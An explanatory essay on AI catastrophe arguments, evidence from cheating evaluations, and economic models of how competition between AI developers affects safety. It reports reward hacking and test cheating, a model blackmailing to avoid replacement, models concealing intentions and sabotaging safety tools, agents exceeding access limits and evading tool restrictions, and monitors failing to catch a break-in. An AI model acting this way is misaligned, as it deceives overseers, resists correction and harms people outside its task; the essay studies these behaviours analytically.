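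This is the weakest step. Inconsistent preferences can make an agent waste resources, but it doesn't follow that a trained neural network will get rid of all of them, or that whatever goal remains will extend beyond the current task. An AI whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet and then stop has little reason to acquire more resources. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom later defended a version of the claim as the "instrumental convergence thesis". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the original arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built a formal model of them. Such a model can show what follows for an agent that already has a fixed goal, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such agents.

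The small-target premise is easier to illustrate. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. He called this a technical failure, meaning that the designers want the right thing but build something else. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular algorithm. Yudkowsky may have misdescribed the proposal, but changing the algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty, because anything a machine can measure may diverge from happiness. The philosopher Michael Prinzing argues more generally, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, that most final goals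 we could give an AI can be fulfilled in "perverse" ways.

Omohundro gave a simpler example, in which a chess robot is rewarded for the number in its games-won counter. The quickest way for it to get a high score is to edit the counter. When an AI passes the check without doing the job, it is called reward hacking, and it is now a common problem.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had been close to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, stated the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. When Goertzel blogged about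 his latest AGI work in 2010, commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he didn't kill everybody.

His answer, an essay on the website of the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), attacked the "Scary Idea" behind such comments, which he worded as the claim that AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel complained that nobody had written out the argument for it, so he assembled one from four claims, accepted that the conclusion followed, and then said what he thought of each:

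| Claim | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Doubtful, since values have changed throughout history and take many forms |
| A "hard takeoff" is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and the path there should be gradual |
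| A hard takeoff from an unproven design would probably end badly | Nobody knows, and finding out requires early AGIs to experiment on |

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about an AGI in the physical world relies on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. It also needs a mathematically exact definition of "friendly", but human values are fuzzy and keep shifting. He suspected that any AGI efficient enough to run on real computers would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

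He wanted to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, study their ethics and thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that watched over the world and stopped dangerous technology. He thought delay would also cause deaths, because advanced AGI could cure the diseases that were killing people.

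Believers in the Scary Idea have decent replies. Human values may look robust only because everyone who has held them had a human brain, which an AGI won't have. An AGI toddler with bad goals and some grasp of its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to stop, so experiments on early systems could be falsely reassuring. And even a moderate probability of human extinction is enough to justify great caution. This last reply is correct, but it drops the claim that disaster is "highly likely", which is what Goertzel objected to. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of beliefs shared by the institute's director and its critic, including that humans were on a risky course in general. Three years later they could also have argued about policy, since Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: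 Fears, Promises and Potentials*, took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers.

The demand for a proof of safety has become less convincing. Developers have built AI far more capable than anything Goertzel had in 2010 without such a proof, and humanity has survived. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built, but the people who now worry most about AI mostly ask for better testing and more time. Goertzel's essay doesn't refute the milder claim that safety takes deliberate work, since his own plan consists of deliberate safety work with a possible pause at the end. The weakest part of the plan is the meeting at which humanity decides what to do next, because a field of separate projects has nobody to call it.

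### Engineering, upbringing and customers

A more relaxed view, which requires no special theory of safety, relies on engineers improving AI version by version, as LeCun hopes they will. It also relies on developers raising their systems well and customers refusing to pay for AI that misbehaves.

Gradual engineering requires people to survive failures and to notice them. People have survived every failure so far, but noticing is harder. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models taking hacking tests with set rules. Every model cheated some of the time. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, fewer than half of their answers described the cheating as wrong, and the models' written reasoning often didn't mention it.

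Goertzel expected AGIs to learn values mainly through experience, and this upbringing view has some support. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and gave it information suggesting that it would soon be replaced. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model turned to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, behaviour that closely resembles Omohundro's robot guarding its switch. But Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said that newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that explanation is right, Claude was imitating AI characters in its training text and had not worked out that survival would serve its goals, and better training removed the misconduct it had learned.

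Nobody at Anthropic had meant to teach blackmail, though. Training can teach a model something its developers don't notice, and one learned behaviour can lead to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment from November 2025 in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

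Customers care about safety. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, says of buyers that "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". But customers mostly punish failures they can see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An AI classifier put 17.2% of the complaints under destructive actions, such as deleting files, and only 6.0% under reward hacking. It rated 3.4% of the incidents severe. Reward hacking may draw fewer complaints because a deleted folder is obvious, whereas a program that cheats its way past a test looks finished. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, who would bear most of the harm from an unsafe AGI.

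### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for many developers' models. In the reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 20 models do ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

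| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
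| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which is a potential conflict of interest. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The gap probably reflects, in part, how hard each developer tried. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, account for much of the difference. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 analysed incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One fault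 it identified was "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real. Adding more alignment training reduced this fault on a separate test. Anthropic was therefore testing the effect of effort directly, whereas Gray Swan sees only finished models. Google DeepMind made both an 8.0% model and the 62.8% one, so a developer's name is a poor guide to any particular model.

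The evidence partly supports both sides of the old argument. Models from wealthy, competent companies cheat in half their runs, which would be hard to explain if good behaviour came by default. But OpenAI got the rate below 1% without a proof of safety, as Goertzel would have predicted.

The failures in real use also differ from those Yudkowsky and Omohundro feared most. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. The damage was minimal. Omohundro had predicted that an AI would treat barriers to improving itself "as problems to solve", and Claude treated barriers to its task in much the same way. The agents in the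 break-ins were reckless about finishing their task, but they weren't gathering power for later. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to escape oversight.

None of this can show how a far stronger system would behave. Even for today's models, a low score on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably carry over to other tests. The ranking is different on Gray Swan's measure of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, where Google's newest models are among the best. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the predecessor of the tracker's best performer took forbidden actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's pre-release testing missed the problem behind its break-ins because nobody had thought to try an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real. When the company later recreated the worst incident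 as a simulation, the model responsible was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models were still willing about 30% of the time.

Scale also matters, because an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs. With today's agents, people can fix the resulting problems. If even one of those 8,000 cases could be an irreversible seizure of control, a rate of 0.8% would be far too high.

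### How many projects have to succeed?

Suppose that five projects build AGI, and that each independently has a 90% chance of building it safely. For any number of projects $n$ and probability of safety $p$, the chance of a good outcome depends on what an unsafe AGI can do.

If one failure is fatal, all five must succeed:

$$p^n = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

This calculation would be right if, for example, an unsafe AGI could release an engineered disease before anybody stopped it. The claim that many projects mean many draws from an urn relies on the same calculation. For the chance that all five projects are safe to return to 90%, each would have to be about 98% safe.

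If the first system gets far enough ahead to determine the outcome by itself, the chance is $p$, or 90%, no matter how careless the other four projects are.

If one safe system protects everyone, all five must fail before there is a disaster:

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.1^5 = 0.99999$$

Goertzel's AGI Nanny would put the world in this position if somebody built a safe one in time and people let it police the others.

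The chance of a safe outcome with the same five projects therefore ranges from 59% to over 99.9%, depending on what we assume an unsafe AGI could do, and this assumption matters more than a few percentage points of reliability. If defence is easy, more projects are better, but if attack is easy, it is better to have fewer projects or for the worst ones to improve.

Gray Swan's figures suggest that real projects aren't equally careful. Suppose four of five projects are each 97.5% safe and the fifth is 60% safe, for an average of 90%. If any one failure is fatal, the chance of a good outcome falls to 54%. Making the four careful projects perfect would raise it only to 60%, while making the careless one 80% safe would raise it to 72%. In this case, a safety researcher might do more good by helping the worst project than by joining the best.

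The assumption that projects fail independently is the least realistic. Projects use similar training methods, train their models on much of the same internet text and hire each other's staff, so they can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose half of each project's 10% risk is shared. There is then a 5% chance that a common flaw makes all five fail. Without a common flaw, each fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%.

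| What an unsafe AGI can do | No shared risk | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is fatal | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| Only the first system matters | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One safe system protects everyone | 99.999% | 95% | 90% |

If a single failure is fatal, shared risk helps, because failures tend to happen together and it is more likely that no project fails. Shared risk hurts if one safe system would protect everyone, because when one project fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In that case, the chance of disaster rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. In the last column, five projects carry the same risk as one.

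The evidence suggests that the real field lies somewhere between projects that fail independently and projects that all fail together. The blackmail that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4 also appeared in other developers' models, every model in AISI's study cheated, and AISI lists break-ins during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within a short period. These are signs of common causes, but cheating rates differed almost eightyfold, which is hard to reconcile with projects that all fail together.

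Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents worked in teams on shared tasks, so the experiments don't show that one company's agents would corrupt another's. They do suggest that this could happen if the agents worked on the same code, in which case even a careful developer's agents would be only as reliable as the agents they worked with.

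### What safety costs, and who pays

Whether every project will use a safety method depends on how much it adds to the money or time needed to build a system, or how much it reduces the system's ability. GOLEM is the extreme case, a design so expensive to run that its possible safety helps nobody. Bostrom describes a milder case, in which safety takes six months of extra work. Researchers have used formal models of competition to examine whether a project with close rivals would do that work.

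Part of the work of making AGI safe is discovering a method, and the rest is using it. A project that publishes its method can save the others the work of discovering it. Suppose that one of the five projects finds a way to raise its chance of building safely from 90% to 98%, and that one failure is fatal. If the project keeps the method secret, the chance of a good outcome rises from 59% to 64%. If all five adopt it, the chance rises to 90%, so most of the discovery's value comes from other projects using it.

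Projects that use safety methods designed elsewhere still have to apply them, which can take a lot of computing and staff time. After its break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new live monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. At AISI, people read transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results, which delays publication.

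Methods that also improve the product should spread fairly easily. An agent that cheats less is a better agent, and a developer can charge for that. A struggling company seems to have much less reason to pay for monitors on its internal experiments, since customers never see the monitors and they may slow its researchers down. Publishing the design doesn't change that, but a law, an insurer or a large customer might.

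Developers also cannot publish everything. Anthropic released the full transcript of its worst break-in for others to study, but withheld the names of the organisations in its later website cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Gray Swan publishes its scores for free but keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

If every project adopts the same safety method, they all share its flaws. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed its worst break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole thing as a simulation. Any other project that had copied the monitor would have missed the same kind of attack.

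## Does adding competitors make each one less careful?

A project with a close rival loses ground whenever it stops to do safety work, so competition could make projects less careful. Researchers have modeled this mathematically since 2013, and in nearly all of their models a project takes more risk once it has a rival. The models differ on what happens as more rivals join, and in one, each newcomer makes every project slightly more careful.

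### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. If the winner's safety is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

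A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and its AI would then be safe with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets the value of a rival's success, 1 − e, with probability s. The second team therefore holds back as long as

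$$(1-e)s \ge s-D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving up first place, so it sets its safety at D/e (its lead divided by enmity), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. The second team would have to drop its safety to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If the leader tried for a safety of 0.5, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

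The number of teams matters because it affects the lead. If n teams draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 1, they cut that range into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the expected gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, and the expected risk of disaster is

$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives the same figures. A team on its own has nobody to hurry it and takes no risk, so the first rival does far more damage than the next three. (Having no rivals carries dangers of its own, which the model leaves out.)

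Halving the enmity among five teams to e = 0.5 lowers the risk to 67%, about as much as removing three teams would. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge.

Whether adding competitors increases the risk depends on whether capability has a ceiling. If it does, adding teams narrows the gap between the best two, which raises the risk. If capabilities instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling, the expected gap and the risk are the same with two teams as with fifty. In either case, only the top two teams matter when capabilities are public, so a newcomer who enters in third place or lower has no effect. This is reassuring about most of the 72 AGI projects that existed in 2020.

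### The effect of knowing where you stand

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They thought total ignorance was close to the real position of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

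| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know their positions in it. A team without that knowledge has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its safety almost to nothing. Leaders that can see they are well ahead become more careful, but when capabilities are this close together, there are too few such leaders to offset the added risk from close races.

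Adding teams raises the risk even when the teams have no information, though for a different reason. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, so the expected harm from cutting safety falls as more teams join.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 5, so that skipping every precaution closes only a fifth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

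The finding that races are more dangerous when rivals know each other's positions has not held up well. In the 2013 model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this so that an advantage only improves the odds. Rivals who learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are level and race harder. When a small lead is unlikely to decide the race, the relaxing effect is larger, so public information is safer than private. The paper's example is from the first nuclear race. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would have done nothing to help America get one.

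They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause harm. The more the loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side relies on the other to take them.

A large lead doesn't always make rivals more careful, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when a state will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in this line of work, a larger gap between bitter enemies raises the risk. The D/e rule can't produce that result, because a team in the 2013 model never prefers a disaster to its rival's win.

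### A prize not worth winning

The most direct study of fragmentation is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). In their model, each firm divides its money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed, however many firms share them.

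As the pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. A firm with one equal rival already expects to win half the time, so speed can gain it at most the other half, whereas a firm with four equal rivals can gain up to four-fifths. The firm with four rivals also has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AGI, because another firm will probably build AGI first.

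Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but they race for it anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A toy version, much simpler than the economists' own model, shows how this can happen. Each of n equal firms puts a share a of its resources into speed. Its chance of arriving first is proportional to that share, and the share is also the probability that its AGI brings doom. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. When each firm does the best it can given what the others do, they all choose

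$$a=\frac{n-1}{3n-1}$$

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Expected value to each firm | Value of quitting if the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

With four firms, all would be better off if AGI were impossible, yet any firm that quit would be even worse off. The critical number depends on the payoffs and is three here. If doom is L times as bad for a firm as winning the prize is good, the critical number is 2 + 1/L, so if L is 10, three firms are enough to exceed it. Greater fear of doom makes firms more careful, but they still don't quit.

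The economists used their model to compare policies:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms, which reduces the pull towards speed.
- Limits on resources such as computing power delay AGI in every case, but they lower the risk of doom only above the critical number. Below it, extra resources make firms safer, because they can afford more safety work as well as more speed. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.
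- A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course should lead its rivals to slow down too.
- A cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful. Since it is also one more competitor, the benefit depends on its staying cautious.

The commitment result is the most surprising, and the toy version reproduces it. If one of two firms binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%, its rival's best reply is to drop to about 15%. The risk of doom falls from 20% to 13%. Both firms gain, but the careful firm's expected value rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, while its rival's nearly doubles. Once the rival has slowed down, the careful firm would do best to go back up to 18%, so a promise it could quietly drop would persuade nobody.

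### When a third rival calms the race

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a market in which every developer ends up with a product to sell and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a product more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past some unknown point, the technology causes a catastrophe that kills everyone.

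No developer gains by being stricter than the loosest one, because this loses customers without making anybody safer. So they all choose the same level, and the keenest competitor determines what that level is. Polborn works out the probability of catastrophe in a simple case:

$$P=\left[1+\frac{n^2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1+v/n}{\alpha v}\right]^{-1}$$

Here v is how much the keenest developer values winning compared with how much it fears catastrophe, and α is how strongly customers favour the less restricted product. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of an atomic bomb setting off the oceans or the atmosphere. That amounts to a v of zero. He later accepted a risk below three in a million.

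With v = 0.1, a developer would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten extra points in its chance of winning. With α = 30, being 1% less restricted improves a developer's odds against a rival by about a third. At these values, the probability of catastrophe is highest with two developers, at 42%, and falls to 39% with three and 32% with five.

The difference comes from who suffers the consequences of carelessness. In the 2013 model, a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, a developer that crosses the line dies however many others there are. Its gain from being slightly stronger also shrinks as competitors are added, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

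This is a point in favour of a larger field, but a narrow one. All the developers in the model face the same unknown line, so extra developers don't add extra chances of an accident. If each product could fail independently and the developers behaved as before, two with a 42% risk each would cause a catastrophe 66% of the time, and five with a 32% risk each would cause one 85% of the time, so the world would be in more danger even though each developer was more careful. Polborn also assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium, although everybody being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too.

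Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put realistic numbers on the race. Labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slowly gives safety research more time, so the question is how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. Gan calls this the hurdle:

$$\text{hurdle}=nr+\kappa(n-1)\pi$$

The monthly discount rate, r, measures impatience. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay whenever it lowered the hazard by at least r, or 0.25%. Three competing labs would require a reduction of at least 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points. The other 0.5 points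 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

| Model | One developer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (e = 1, public capabilities) | 0% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Gan | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |
| Polborn (v = 0.1, α = 30) | 0% | 42% | 39% | 32% |

The levels in each row depend on what the researchers assumed, so only the pattern along the row is informative. For example, Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at the scenario's speed. In every row, most of the danger comes from adding the first rival. Going from three developers to five changes the risk much less, and does not always increase it.

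### Rivals that can answer each other

In most of the models so far, each side chooses only once. Real companies watch each other for years, and a company that speeds up can expect its rivals to respond soon after.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once either firm's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The more capable firm can either race ahead or pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

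Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety would then reduce their growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms would prefer to do so if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. Even then, one firm might gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, without any government making them. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

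Openness helps sustain restraint here, unlike in the 2013 model, because a firm that can keep new capabilities to itself for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a practical worry because companies use models internally before releasing them.

Greater danger may not always make rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Greater catastrophic risk makes this region larger. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because the two models treat second place differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning money while they wait, whereas in the suicide region the follower is doomed anyway, so a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better than none. Enmity in the 2013 model likewise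 makes coming second worse. Telling rivals that AGI is dangerous may slow them down if they can accept coming second, but otherwise it may have no effect.

How careful developers are also depends on how close the prize is. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who imitate whoever is doing best. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. When the prize is far off, this third group keeps most of the field safe, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. When the prize is near, a developer who skips precautions can win before anyone can respond.

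In Han and colleagues' model, if unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, the outcome depends on how likely they are to cause a disaster. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without intervention. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but the population drifts towards recklessness. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk, and a rule against it would do more harm than good. With more developers in each race, the middle range extends above 78%, because a single reckless developer is enough to beat the safe ones. Han and colleagues also warn that advertising AGI as imminent may make developers less careful.

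Competition can even make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technology, each of which can release a product now or test it privately and release it later. A strong first-mover advantage leads both to release too early. But if private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to go first and find out whether the product is safe, so too little is released. This requires that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does lasting damage, which is roughly true of a bad chatbot but would not be true of an AGI that escaped control.

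### One winner, costly safety and a fixed pool

The race models that find the strongest effect from adding competitors assume a single winner. That assumption would be about right if takeoff were fast and the first AGI ended the competition, but today several companies sell comparable models and customers can switch between them. Gan allows for this by making a head start helpful but not decisive. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. With three labs, making head starts half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Removing one lab instead lowers it to 53%. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch might therefore reduce the pressure on labs without closing any of them.

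The models also assume that every precaution slows a developer down. That is wrong for safety work that also improves the product, such as training agents to cheat less, and competition should encourage such work. The models apply to precautions that customers can't see and that delay a release, such as holding back a finished AI system until outsiders have tested it.

Even when safety work succeeds, a race can cancel part of the gain. In Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. The risk would fall to 63% if labs kept to the same speed, but they speed up because faster development has become less dangerous. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to 54%, but the labs also raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from their customers.

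The effect of adding competitors depends partly on whether they share a fixed pool of resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, but a real newcomer usually brings its own investors and computers. In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power. If each also brings its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive to win the prize peaks at three labs, and beyond that each lab may slow down a little. The total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because more labs could have an accident.

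So adding labs can make the field more dangerous even if none of them becomes less careful, and a regulator who assessed each lab separately would miss the added danger.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the framework that governs how it tests and releases dangerous models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

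Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause, which lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. The clause resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful developer sets the level of care for everyone. It also resembles the developers in Han's simulation who copy their rivals, and who increase safety when the prize is distant. But those developers copy careful rivals as well as careless ones, while OpenAI's clause adds no safeguards when a rival is careful. The clause didn't lower any safeguard by itself, and its conditions, if OpenAI keeps to them, would make it difficult to loosen safeguards quietly.

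The same revision addressed speed. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), OpenAI was relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development, although it had not abandoned testing by people. Automated tests aren't necessarily worse, since a company can run many more of them. But models sometimes cheat on tests, and catching them still takes people, so some cheating may go unnoticed when the schedule leaves no time for human review.

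Anthropic's change was larger. Its original safety policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A new version removed this requirement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy relies on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review, and includes an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

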